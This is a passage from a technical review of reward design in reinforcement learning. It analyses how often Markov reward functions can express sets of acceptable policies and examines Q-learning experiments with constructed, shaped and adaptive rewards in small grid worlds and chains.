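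Zero entropy is different because the agent follows a single fixed path and may never visit some states. A good policy ties with any policy that differs from it only in an unvisited state. With three actions, at least three policies tie, so no reward function can express a SOAP of two, which must leave one out. If each action's next state is chosen uniformly at random, a policy visits all four states with probability (3/4)(2/4)(1/4), or about 9%. The average fraction of expressible pairs is then below 1%. A discount factor of 0 has a similar effect because only the first action matters, so each policy ties with 26 others.

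If every policy reaches every state, the fraction for the equal criterion depends only on the numbers of states, actions and good policies, not on the particular transition probabilities. The authors' warning is therefore somewhat puzzling, because all the environments they drew should give the same fraction, apart from sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The warning would make more sense if some transition probabilities were exactly zero, or if the program they ran differed from the one assumed here.

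### The gap between the equal and range criteria

The direct count also raises a question about the published gap between the two criteria. The range criterion is generally more permissive, but both criteria allow the same tasks when a SOAP contains exactly two policies.

To see why, suppose that every policy reaches every state and that some reward function makes two good policies better than all the others. If the two have equal value, that reward function already satisfies the equal criterion. If one is worse, changing its action in some single state improves it. The improved policy is better than a good one, so it must be the other good policy. The two therefore differ in exactly one state. A reward function that gives 0 for every action either of them takes and −1 for all other actions then makes them equal in value and better than every other policy.

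Unreachable states can't make the two criteria give different results for pairs either. With three or more actions, a pair in which either policy leaves a state unvisited fails under both criteria, for the reason given above. With two actions, such a pair can succeed only if the policies differ only at an unvisited state. They then have the same value under every reward function, so the criteria give the same result. If both good policies visit every state, the previous argument applies even if some bad policies don't.

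The smallest sets for which the criteria give different results contain three policies, as in the example Abel and colleagues use to separate them, which accepts every policy except BB in the two-state environment. In the default environment, the range criterion allows the 108 triples counted above and another 1,944 in which one policy differs from the second in only one state and from the third in only one other state. For example, suppose policy Q differs from policy P only in state 1, and policy R differs from P only in state 2. The bad policy most similar to them, S, takes Q's action in state 1, R's action in state 2, and P's actions elsewhere. A reward function can give 0 for S's actions in states 1 and 2, 1 for P's actions there, and 0 for the action that all four share in each remaining state, with a large penalty for everything else. S is then worth 0, the three good policies are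 worth more, and all other policies are worth less.

Any expressible set must be connected by changes in one state at a time, and no other triples are. The total is 2,052 of 85,320 triples, or 2.4%, compared with 0.13% under the equal criterion. The first percentage is many times the second, but both would be close to zero on a plot.

If the SOAPs contained two policies by default, the gap should be absent from the curves that use this default. Abel and colleagues do not say which curves show the gap. Several features of the experiment could explain a wider gap, but we can't tell from the paper's description which ones did.

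The appendix gives two as the default size of the SOAPs, but a few sentences later it describes drawing a size at random between 1 and the total number of policies, then drawing SOAPs of that size. Under the second description, sizes in the default environment would range from 1 to 81. Averaged over these sizes, the equal criterion would allow about 2.6% of SOAPs and the range criterion at least 4.0%.

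Part of the difference comes from very large SOAPs. If a reward function ranks a set of policies above all others, reversing the sign of every reward ranks that set below all others. Under the range criterion, a SOAP is therefore expressible exactly when the set of policies it excludes is expressible. For this reason, every SOAP that excludes one policy is expressible, as are 10% of those that exclude two. Under the equal criterion, none of these SOAPs is expressible in this environment. But the expressible fraction under the equal criterion is near zero for most sizes between 1 and 81, so a typical data point would be near zero too.

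Another possibility is that the experiment used rewards that depend only on the state. The paper's definition of a reward function permits this, and its pseudocode refers to "state-visitation distributions". However, a proof in the appendix defines these distributions over states and actions together. With state-only rewards, the criteria can give different results even for pairs.

An environment with two states, Left and Right, and two actions has four deterministic policies, which form six pairs. Suppose the actions lead to Left with different probabilities, and each policy spends a different amount of discounted time there. If one state gives more reward than the other, each state has a single best action, so only one policy is optimal. If both give the same reward, all four policies tie. The equal criterion therefore allows none of these pairs, because no two policies can be optimal unless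 all four are. The range criterion allows two. If Left gives more reward, the two policies that spend the most time there are better than the other two, and if Right gives more, the two that spend the least time in Left are better.

The paper also prints the program only for the equal criterion, so it is uncertain exactly which program produced the range results. Numerical error could also have affected the results. When transition probabilities are lopsided, some states are very hard to reach, and the best margin for an expressible SOAP may be so small that a solver can't distinguish it from zero.

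### Whether random tasks resemble real ones

Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not confined to "manufactured corner cases". For uniformly random sets of policies, the direct count is stronger evidence of this than the sample. In the default environment, 90% of pairs are inexpressible, and in larger environments almost all are. With nine states and four actions, 27 in every 262,143 pairs are expressible, or about 0.01%.

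However, people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random. The two policies in a random pair differ in 2.7 of the four states on average, and usually nothing connects them except that the sampling procedure put both in the good set. A designer who accepts more than one policy normally has a reason, such as not caring which action the agent takes in some state, and that reason affects whether the task is expressible.

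The rule "never take action B in state 1" allows two actions in that state and three in each of the others, so it accepts 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 of the 81 policies. It is expressible, like any list of allowed actions. A randomly chosen set of 54 policies is almost certain to be inexpressible under the equal criterion, because only 12 of roughly 2 × 10²¹ such sets consist of all combinations of some allowed actions. The decline with SOAP size therefore occurs because larger random sets are less likely to have this form, not because permissive tasks are hard to express.

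The 81 policies form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 of these can be specified by listing which actions are allowed in each state. If most real tasks can be specified this way, the fraction measured on randomly chosen tasks greatly understates how often a real task has a suitable reward function.

Other natural tasks have no reward function. In the obstacle-circling task from Abel and colleagues, the two good policies choose different actions at every point around the obstacle. Two randomly chosen policies often differ this much too, but here the difference is part of the task. Tasks that require consistency, alternation or memory of an earlier choice tend to lack a reward function for the same reason. If a designer mostly has tasks like these, few of them will have a reward function that depends only on the current state and action, even though the tasks are easy to describe.

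The fraction of useful tasks that a reward function can express thus depends mainly on the mix of tasks, and uniform sampling does not measure that mix. One could estimate the fraction by collecting tasks that designers had written down, translating them into sets of policies and running the same linear program on them.

### Rankings of policies and trajectories

Abel and colleagues sampled only SOAPs, though they expected the findings to extend to policy and trajectory orderings with little complication. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) counted policy orderings exactly for one small environment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The environment has two states and two actions, and reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of its four policies.

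In such an environment, only two independent combinations of the four rewards affect how policies compare, so each reward function can be pictured as a direction in a plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies swaps order twice, which produces the 12 rankings. In the environment where the agent alternates between Left and Right whatever it does, some swaps coincide, leaving eight rankings. For instance, AA and BA swap at the same moment as AB and BB because both swaps depend only on the rewards in Left. Rankings of the four possible two-step trajectories in this environment have the same structure, so again eight of 24 are expressible.

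In an environment with four states and three actions, the fraction is far smaller. Only eight independent combinations of the 12 rewards affect comparisons between policies. The 81 policies form 3,240 pairs, and the order of each pair switches at a boundary where the two policies tie. By a standard bound, these boundaries divide the possible rewards into at most about 1.5 × 10²¹ regions, each with one strict ranking. There are 81!, or about 5.8 × 10¹²⁰, conceivable rankings, so a reward function can express fewer than one in 10⁹⁹ of them.

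Few designers would want to rank all 81 policies, however, and short partial rankings are much easier to express. If every policy reaches every state, then for any two policies, some reward function ranks the first above the second. The fraction of orderings that a reward function can express can therefore range from all to almost none, depending on how many comparisons the designer makes and which policies they involve.

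## Q-learning in a small grid world with a constructed reward

The sampling experiment shows only how often a suitable reward function exists. In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used their linear program to build a reward function, trained Q-learning agents on it, and compared them with agents trained on the environment's usual reward. This is the most direct test of whether agents can learn from a constructed reward, though it is very small.

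### The grid

The environment is the grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the fire is directly below the goal. Entering the goal or the fire ends the episode. In each of the other nine open cells, the agent can go up, down, left or right. The letters X, Y and Z mark three cells discussed later.

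| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | open | open | open | Goal |
| Middle row | open | Wall | X | Fire |
| Bottom row | Start | open | Z | Y |

The agent doesn't always move in the direction it chooses. In the textbook version, which Czech Technical University's *Grid-world ad Russell* reproduces, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Abel and colleagues raised the slip probability from 0.2 to 0.35, so the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.65 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.175. If it runs into the wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is.

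Abel and colleagues' "regular reward" gives +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire, and 0 for every other step.

### Two very cautious policies

The task is a set of acceptable policies (SOAP) with two members. Abel and colleagues describe both as extremely cautious around the fire. In the cells next to it, they choose a safe action at right angles to the way forward and rely on slips to make progress. The probabilities for cell X, to the left of the fire, show why this odd behaviour makes sense:

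| Action in X | Enters the fire | Moves up | Moves down | Stays in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Up | 0.175 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Down | 0.175 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.175 |
| Left | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.65 |

From X, left is the only action that can never lead into the fire. An agent that keeps choosing left stays against the wall until it slips up or down, which takes almost three steps on average, and half of those slips take it down, away from the goal. Up leads to the cell beside the goal, but an agent that keeps choosing up until it leaves X ends up in the fire 21% of the time.

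In Y, below the fire, the only safe action is down, into the edge of the grid. Each time the agent takes it, the agent stays in Y with probability 0.825 and slips left with probability 0.175, so it takes nearly six steps on average to leave. This is the right behaviour for a designer who wants the agent never to enter the fire, though an observer might think the agent was stuck.

The linear program found a reward function that expresses the set of two policies, which is possible only if the policies differ in exactly one cell. That cell can't be X or Y, where only one action is safe.

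Both policies must also visit all nine cells. If one of them never visited some cell, it would tie with the three policies that differ from it only there, and the set has room for just one of those. The only way into Y is from Z, by moving or slipping to the right. An agent that chooses left in Z can slip up or down but never right, so neither acceptable policy chooses left in Z. (These deductions assume that the program worked as printed.)

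The designer has therefore fixed the action in eight cells and allowed two actions in the ninth. Only two of the grid's 262,144 policies are acceptable, so a policy chosen at random has a 1 in 131,072 chance of being acceptable.

### Training and scoring

The appendix by Abel and colleagues gives most of the training settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Exploration | A random action with probability 0.2, otherwise the greedy one |
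| Learning rate | 0.1, constant throughout training |
| Episode length | 10 steps |
| Training length | 250 episodes |
| Repetitions | 50 runs |

Each agent thus takes at most 2,500 steps to learn a table of 36 entries. The appendix does not give the discount factor or the initial table entries for this experiment. Initial entries can affect how fast an agent learns. In *Tiered Reward* (2022), a later paper on reward design, all rewards are zero or negative and the tables start at zero, so actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has, and it explores systematically. The constructed reward would have had the same advantage over the regular reward if it was mostly negative and the tables started at zero.

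After each episode, Abel and colleagues compared the agent's greedy policy with the nearest acceptable policy. The score rises as the two differ in fewer cells, reaching 1.0 when they match completely. A greedy policy chosen at random would match in about 28% of the cells.

According to the appendix, only cells that the greedy policy reaches count towards the score. This doesn't affect perfect scores, because an agent that acts like an acceptable policy wherever it goes will eventually visit all nine cells, but it does affect lower ones. If the score is the fraction of matching cells, one wrong action lowers it by a ninth when the agent reaches every cell, but by a fifth when it reaches only five.

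The score also counts all mistakes equally. Choosing to move right in X, which leads into the fire with probability 0.65, lowers the score as much as a harmless detour near the start. A score slightly below 1.0 therefore doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

A perfect score is also limited evidence, because the agent needs to match only one of the two policies. An agent trained on a reward function built for just one of them could earn the same score, even though that reward would make the other policy suboptimal and so fail to express the task. One could test whether the reward makes both policies optimal by checking whether the agent learns equal values for the two acceptable actions in the cell where the policies differ.

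### What the agents learned

Agents trained on the constructed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Those trained on the regular reward improved more slowly, and their average score levelled off slightly lower. The paper plots these results as curves with 95% confidence intervals but does not give the final scores in the text.

The first result is informative because the linear program does not guarantee fast learning. It maximizes the smallest loss in start-state value from any single wrong action. This loss is the action's shortfall in value multiplied by how often the agent visits the cell, so mistakes in rarely visited cells cause little loss.

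With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent following a cautious policy that goes up the left side, along the top row, and up from Z makes about 1.5 discounted visits to the start cell but only 0.09 to Y. A wrong action in Y must therefore be roughly 16 times as bad as one in the start cell to cause the same loss. The program can reach its best margin while leaving only a small difference between right and wrong actions in the cells the agent visits most, and small differences are hard to learn from noisy experience. The agents succeeded, so the solution used here did not have this problem to a serious degree.

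### Why the regular reward scores lower

Abel and colleagues explain that the regular reward has a lower final score because it makes different policies optimal. They add in the appendix that "one is not necessarily better or worse than the other". The score measures closeness to two policies the designer chose, which the regular reward was never meant to produce. If the designer had instead chosen the policies that are optimal under the regular reward, the constructed reward from this experiment might have scored lower.

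Abel and colleagues attribute the difference to the acceptable policies' caution near the fire. However, the regular reward also favours caution, because it penalises delay only through discounting. The paper does not work out the optimal policies under this reward, but the grid is small enough to calculate them directly:

| Discount factor | Best action in X | Best action in Y | Best action in Z |
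|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Up | Down | Up |
| 0.90 | Left | Down | Up |
| 0.95 | Left | Down | Left, by about 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | Left | Down | Left |

Left becomes the best action in X once the discount factor exceeds about 0.78. Unless the experiment used a lower value, the best actions next to the fire under the regular reward are the same as those in the two acceptable policies. In that case, the difference in scores must come from other cells or from agents that had not finished learning.

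Z is one candidate, because left and up are almost equally good there under the regular reward with a discount factor of 0.95, the default in the sampling experiment. They differ by 0.00004, which an agent couldn't reliably detect in 2,500 noisy steps. Suppose the acceptable policies choose up in Z, and half of the agents trained on the regular reward prefer left there but otherwise match. The average score would then be about 0.94, which is consistent with a curve slightly below the top. Mistakes in other cells could produce the same average.

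Abel and colleagues describe the agents as having converged, but a flat curve doesn't prove that they had reached an optimal policy. With a constant learning rate, new experiences keep changing the table entries, so an agent can alternate between two actions of nearly equal value while the average over 50 runs stays level.

The result also depends on which reward counts as the regular one. Many versions of this grid penalise the agent for every step, and the size of the penalty affects how much risk is worth taking. In an exercise from aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, an online collection of the textbook's exercises, students find every step reward at which the optimal policy changes. Sowerby and colleagues give the grid's original rewards as −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. If we add that step penalty to the version with more slips, at a discount factor of 0.95, the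 best action in X changes from left to up, though up is better by only about 0.001. The regular reward would then favour riskier behaviour than the acceptable policies allow.

### How much the constructed reward gives away

Under the regular reward, the agent receives nothing until it enters the goal or the fire. An agent that acts at random reaches the fire in 11.4% of ten-step episodes and the goal in only 3.5%, so it would take about 29 episodes on average to receive its first +1. The value would then have to spread back through the table to the start, five moves away. Because of the ten-step limit, even an agent that follows the cautious route without exploring reaches the goal in only about 68% of episodes.

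For the constructed reward, by contrast, the designer tells the program which actions are acceptable in every cell, and the program computes a reward function from this information. One function that expresses the task gives 0 for every action that an acceptable policy takes and −1 for every other action. An agent trained on it could identify the right action in each cell from the immediate reward alone, without learning anything about the goal or the fire. The program may return a different function, but it computes every function from the same detailed information.

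Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that fast learning is expected "given the amount of knowledge contained in the SOAP". A designer who knows only where the goal and the fire are would have to work out the acceptable policies before running the linear program, so the experiment doesn't show that such a designer would do better with it.

The two rewards differ in which policies they make optimal and in how much guidance they give along the way, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. One way to isolate the effect of guidance is to compare several reward functions that make the same policy optimal. Sowerby and colleagues did this in the textbook grid and found that learning speed still varied considerably.

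### Whether the result extends to other tasks

The experiment covers one environment, one task and one learning algorithm. Repeating it 50 times shows how much the result varies by chance during training, but not how it would change with a different grid or a different pair of policies. The agent's table of values is also tiny. In larger problems, agents have to estimate values for situations they have never seen, and an error in one estimate can affect many others.

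The experiment also lacks a comparison with a task that no reward function can express. In one such task, using each action exactly once across two states, a designer could still reward AB alone. An agent trained on that reward would learn AB and get a perfect score, because AB is acceptable. The score wouldn't show that the reward failed to express the whole set of acceptable policies, so an experiment with inexpressible tasks would need a different measure. It would also have to specify what is lost when an agent learns one acceptable policy but the reward ranks the others too low.

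Abel and colleagues have some reason to expect their findings to extend to policy and trajectory orderings. The linear programs for all three kinds of task have a similar form, and a SOAP under the equal criterion is a special case of a policy ordering, with one group of policies ranked above another. In the appendix, they also suggest measuring an agent's progress on an ordering by how high its greedy policy, or the trajectories it produces, rank.

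These reasons are stronger for constructing rewards than for learning from them. When a ranking leaves some policies out, every reward function that fits it may make an unranked policy optimal, as in the earlier example where Alice ranked three of four policies. An agent that learned perfectly would then follow an unranked policy, which the proposed measure could not score. With trajectory orderings, a reward function can also rank fixed-length sequences correctly without determining what the agent should do after the last step. None of the paper's experiments trains agents on either kind of task.

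Devidze tested designed rewards in an environment where the agent's location varies continuously. Some agents used Q-learning, with the location divided into steps of 0.01 or 0.005, and others used REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly instead of storing a table of values. Devidze measured performance by the environment's original reward instead of by similarity to a chosen policy. The designed rewards came from a different method than those in the grid experiment, so the results do not replicate it.

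Later accounts of the paper give the grid experiment little weight. The paper won one of six Outstanding Paper Awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The award citation, in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, praises the theory and the algorithm but doesn't mention the trained agents. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* leaves out the experiment. Lecture slides in McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) include it, but list as a limitation that the work ignores learning dynamics.

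No replication appears to have been published, and neither the paper nor its appendix links to code. The environment is simple enough to rebuild in an afternoon, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose the discount factor and the initial table entries. The calculations for X and Z show that the discount factor alone can change which actions the regular reward favours.

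## Many reward functions for one policy: which are learned fastest

Sowerby and colleagues chose one target policy and compared only reward functions that make it optimal. These functions all express the same task, so any difference in learning speed comes from how well they guide the agent to that policy.

### Five thousand rewards for the same policy

The environment is again the textbook grid with the goal and the fire, but now with the standard slip probability of 0.2. The target policy specifies one action in every cell. Rewards depend only on the cell the agent is in. A reward function is correct if an agent that maximises it follows the target policy from every cell.

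Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random reward functions, each with a value between −1 and 1 for every cell. About 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, were correct. Dividing the functions equally among the grid's 262,144 policies would have given each policy only about 38.

They then trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 steps on each correct reward function, averaged the results over 1,000 runs, and found large differences in how quickly the agents' preferences matched the target policy. Their measure is

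correct actions = Σₜ 1[ argmaxₐ Q(sₜ, a) = π⁺(sₜ) ],

where π⁺ is the target policy and the bracket counts 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. At each step, one looks up the action the agent currently values most in its current cell, and adds one if this is the target action. Exploratory moves do not lower the count, because it depends on what the agent prefers and not on what it does.

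Total reward would be a misleading measure here, because doubling every reward doubles the total without changing the behavior of an agent whose table starts at zero. The count of correct actions, however, gives more weight to cells the agent visits often, so an agent can score well while still preferring the wrong action in a rarely visited cell next to the fire.

### Action gap and subjective discount

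Sowerby and colleagues looked for properties of a reward function that predict fast learning. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the gap is smaller than the errors in the agent's value estimates, the agent often prefers the wrong action. The smallest gap across all states therefore indicates how hard the agent's hardest choice is.

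The other property is the *subjective discount*, the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal for every discount factor from γ̃ up to the environment's own γ. If it is low, even a very short-sighted agent would choose the target policy. The learning agent still uses γ.

Algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster with smaller discount factors, which motivated using the subjective discount to predict learning speed. Among the 5,000 correct reward functions, a low subjective discount reliably predicted fast learning, although the correlation was not perfect.

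The correlation in the textbook grid does not hold everywhere. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), lowering the agent's own discount factor in a windy grid with a cliff made a longer, safer route optimal but hardly changed the speed of learning. That experiment changed the discount and kept the reward, so it doesn't contradict the correlation, but it suggests looking for another explanation. Plausibly, under a reward with a low subjective discount, the consequences that distinguish right from wrong actions arrive within a few steps, so less information has to travel back through the table.

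To construct such rewards, Sowerby and colleagues use a linear program that differs from the one in Abel and colleagues' paper. It compares actions in every state instead of comparing whole policies from the start state:

maximise δ, subject to

Q_γ(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q_γ(s, a) + δ

Q_γ̃(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q_γ̃(s, a) + δ

−1 ≤ R ≤ 1

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. Here Q_γ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards, with discount factor γ. The program thus makes the smallest action gap as large as possible under both discount factors. It checks only these two values, so in principle the target policy could fail to be optimal for some discount factor between them.

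The random search found subjective discounts as low as about 0.55, and the linear program can lower the discount to effectively zero. But the action gap then disappears, because rewards depend only on the current state and an agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to prefer any action. Sowerby and colleagues therefore require a gap of at least 0.01.

For the textbook grid, the program set three numbers, which the table compares with the grid's original rewards:

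| | Ordinary step | Goal | Fire | Correct actions in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.04 | +1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Constructed reward | −0.0223 | +0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

Averaged over 100 runs, the constructed reward reduced the number of steps with a wrong preference by 29%, from 16,334 to 11,636. Its penalty for the fire is 63% larger than the goal reward's, and its penalty for each step is 9% smaller.

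When Sowerby and colleagues ran the program for subjective discounts γ̃ between 0 and 1 and trained agents on the resulting reward functions, an intermediate value, rather than the lowest, gave the most correct actions. They suggest that this is a form of regularisation, in which a limited planning horizon protects an agent from errors in its estimates. The shrinking action gap could also contribute. Whatever the cause, a designer has to train agents to find the best value and can't simply minimise γ̃.

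Like the earlier linear programs, this one requires the designer to already know the transition probabilities and the target policy. Its results are therefore mainly useful for general advice about rewards. Sowerby and colleagues developed that advice in a simpler environment.

### Rewarding the goal or penalising each step

This environment is a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, and the goal is at the right end. Its two actions move it one state left or right without slipping. The table lists the reward functions compared in the paper, except a deliberately bad one described below. The gap for equal subgoal rewards is not in the paper and was calculated directly.

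| Reward function | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward: +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 | None, because the gap is below 0.01 |
| Step penalty: 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Combination: +1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| Combination with 19 equal subgoal rewards | About 0.004 | 0.9510 |
| Combination with 19 rising subgoal rewards | Not given | 0.8232 |
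| A separate reward for every state | Not given | 0.2128 |

The gaps are smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal. Under the goal reward, one wasted step there multiplies a value of 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485 by 0.95, which lowers it by 0.0024. Under the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the journey, which lowers the value by 0.0485 after discounting. The gap under the combination is the sum of these two reductions.

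Consistent with the subjective discounts, agents learned at similar speeds under the step penalty and the combination, and more slowly under the goal reward. But the subjective discount distinguishes these three reward functions only because of the 0.01 threshold, since moving right is optimal under each of them for any positive discount factor.

The step penalty helps because the table starts at zero, which makes untried actions look better than tried ones. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent moves left in some state. It receives −1, and the entry for that action falls to −0.1. The entry for moving right is still zero, so the agent will prefer it on the next visit. Under the goal reward, the agent has no such guidance until it first reaches the goal.

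Koenig and Simmons made this argument in 1993. They showed that for an agent starting from a table of zeros, the time to learn under a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under a step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Whether the growth under a goal reward is exponential depends on the environment. In the 60-state chain, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal after 3,540 steps on average if moving left at the left end leaves it in place. If every move to the left sent it back to the start, it would need about 10¹⁸ steps on average.

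A short calculation shows that the difference between the two rewards comes entirely from the initial table. At every state in the chain, the value under the step penalty is 20 times the value under the goal reward, minus 20. Q-learning updates preserve this relationship. An agent with the step penalty and a table of zeros therefore makes the same choices as an agent with the goal reward and a table of ones, given the same random numbers. One is the highest value the goal reward allows, so the second agent starts with optimistic estimates for everything it hasn't tried. A designer who can set the initial table could therefore get the same benefit with the goal reward by starting the table at ones.

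The action gap does not explain the difference. A goal reward of 20 would have the same gap as the step penalty, but an agent whose value table starts at zero would behave just as it does with a goal reward of 1. Comparing gaps makes sense only between rewards on the same scale, and even then it leaves out the effect of the initial values.

### Subgoals and dense rewards

Agents learned more slowly when Sowerby and colleagues added subgoals to the combination. Every third state was a subgoal with a reward of −0.7, compared with −1 for ordinary states.

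The small action gap shows what went wrong. An agent that has just passed a subgoal can turn back and pass it again, so it loses less from wasted steps. With a reward of −0.7, moving on is still better, but near the start the advantage is only about 0.004. At −0.68, turning back would be better and the reward function would no longer express the task. The subjective discount is 0.9510, above the environment's discount factor of 0.95, because the action gap at 0.95 is below the threshold.

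The linear program instead produced subgoal rewards that gradually increase towards the goal. Agents learned significantly faster with these than with equal subgoal rewards.

When every state could have its own reward, the program produced a jagged sequence of values. According to Sowerby and colleagues, this shape allows the largest increases from state to state within the limits of −1 and 1. All rewards before the goal are negative, which keeps the agent from settling at an attractive state along the way. They compared this reward function with another dense one that also makes the target policy optimal but has an action gap near zero. Agents learned much more slowly with the second function, so giving a reward in every state doesn't guarantee fast learning.

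### Evidence from other learning algorithms

Nearly all of these results come from Q-learning with a table. Sowerby and colleagues mention preliminary results with R-max and expect their findings to carry over. R-max is an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and assumes that unfamiliar states are highly rewarding.

Some evidence from neural networks suggests that a step penalty isn't always enough. *NFQ2.0* (2025) applies a neural form of Q-learning to CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Changing only the cost function, it compares a shaped cost, which guides the agent towards the goal area, with one that reflects only the time taken to get there, much like a step penalty. The agent learned substantially faster with the shaped cost, and the paper advises against using the time-based cost alone when an agent learns from scratch. A likely reason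 is that a network doesn't store a separate value for each untried action, so its estimates for those actions change as it learns about others, and the initial optimism that helps a table-based agent may not last. The paper also warns that shaping can distort the result, for instance by favouring a policy that raises the pole quickly but takes longer to balance it.

Few courses of action earn a goal reward, and the reward arrives late. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates these two drawbacks in a mathematically solvable model. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities and receives most of its reward only if it ends up close to a target. It learns by REINFORCE instead of Q-learning.

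When the agent's average endpoint starts far from the target, the learning time is roughly proportional to

exp(d²/2) / d²,

where d is the initial distance in units of the target's effective size, which includes the agent's exploration noise. Increasing d from 3 to 4 makes learning take more than ten times as long. Dividing the episode into more steps, by contrast, had little effect on the time needed to reach the target, and late rewards mainly added a comparatively short phase in which the agent straightened its path.

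This fits the 60-state chain, where the step penalty helps by directing the agent's search. But the model tracks only average updates and leaves out random variation between episodes. That variation is a large part of why it is hard to tell which of many actions earned a late reward, so the model probably understates how much delay slows learning.

### Rewards that adapt to the learner

Devidze studied how an expert who already knows the optimal policy can speed up learning with as few designed rewards as possible. One experiment uses a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The original reward is 10 for leaving through the goal and 0 otherwise, and 10% of the time a different, random action replaces the one the agent chose. The table shows how many episodes a Q-learning agent needed to reach a given share of the total expected reward, always measured with the original reward and averaged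 over 40 runs.

| Reward used for training | Cells with a reward | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Handwritten, five subgoals | 6 | 1,010 | Never | Never |
| Optimised, same five subgoals | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Optimised, five subgoals chosen by the algorithm | 6 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| Optimised, all cells | 49 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
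| Potential-based | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The handwritten reward gives +1 for an optimal action at each subgoal and −1 for any other action there. It fails because the original task's best policy is no longer optimal under it. If we ignore random moves, an agent that returns to the same subgoal every other step collects a discounted total of about 10.3, which is more than it would get for reaching the goal.

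Optimising the rewards at the same five subgoals removes this problem, but the agent still needs 14,252 episodes to reach 95%. The placement of the rewards matters as much as their size, because when the algorithm also chooses the subgoals, the agent needs only 822 episodes, about 4% of the number it needs under the original reward.

*Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state. This never changes which policies are optimal. In this experiment, Φ is the optimal value of each state, so the best action has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action a negative one. The agent learns in 15 episodes because the expert has already solved the task and used the solution to set the rewards.

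Devidze's optimisation favours rewards that make the right action look better even over short horizons, which is similar to aiming for a low subjective discount. The optimised reward for all cells and the potential-based reward both get the best possible score on this criterion, but the agent needs six times as many episodes to reach 95% with the optimised reward as with the potential-based one. Like the subjective discount, the criterion predicts learning speed only approximately.

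All of these rewards stay fixed during training. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024), the expert instead updates the rewards as the agent learns. The expert compares the agent's current policy with the target policy and raises the reward for actions that are better than what the agent does on average. In a four-room grid, REINFORCE agents learned faster with these adaptive rewards than with the original reward or two fixed designs. The advantage was larger for a group of agents that started with different bad habits at the doorways, because a single fixed reward can't address each agent's mistakes. The paper shows these results only as curves, and Devidze et al. caution that the environments are simple and that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

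They also prove that a simplified agent, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reaches the target policy after a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. With each update, the expert rules out the worst remaining action in each state. The proof shows that the adaptive method works, but it doesn't show that adapting the reward is faster, since a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for all others would teach this agent the policy in a single update.

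Devidze also developed a method that needs no expert. The agent learns its own additional rewards from experience and receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A theorem covers the expected learning time in a chain of states with the goal on the right and a dead end on the left. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the expected time is at least 524,288 steps with neither the learned rewards nor the bonus, exactly 1,240 with the bonus alone, and at most 62 with both.

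The first of these figures is far too high. The proof counts only one path to the goal for each path length, although there are many. A direct calculation for a random walk gives about 1,200 steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and about 12,000 until it has learned the whole route. The bonus still makes learning about ten times as fast, but the advantage is not exponential.

In the corresponding experiment, each episode ends after 40 steps, so an agent that moves at random reaches the goal in only about one episode in 700. The full method did better than either part alone with both Q-learning and REINFORCE. When a state on the left offered a small reward of 0.01, several other methods failed or learned suboptimal policies, including the one that used learned rewards without the bonus.

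## Rewards built in tiers from a ranking of policies

The linear programs described so far require the designer to know the transition probabilities and which policies are good. *Tiered Reward*, by Zhou, Sundara Raman, Sowerby and Littman, presents a method that requires less knowledge. The designer sorts the states into tiers, from worst to best, and a simple rule turns the tiers into rewards. The paper also reports experiments that trained agents on these rewards, some of them with neural networks. These experiments come closest to testing whether agents learn policy orderings, which are tasks defined by a ranking of policies.

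### Which policies count as better

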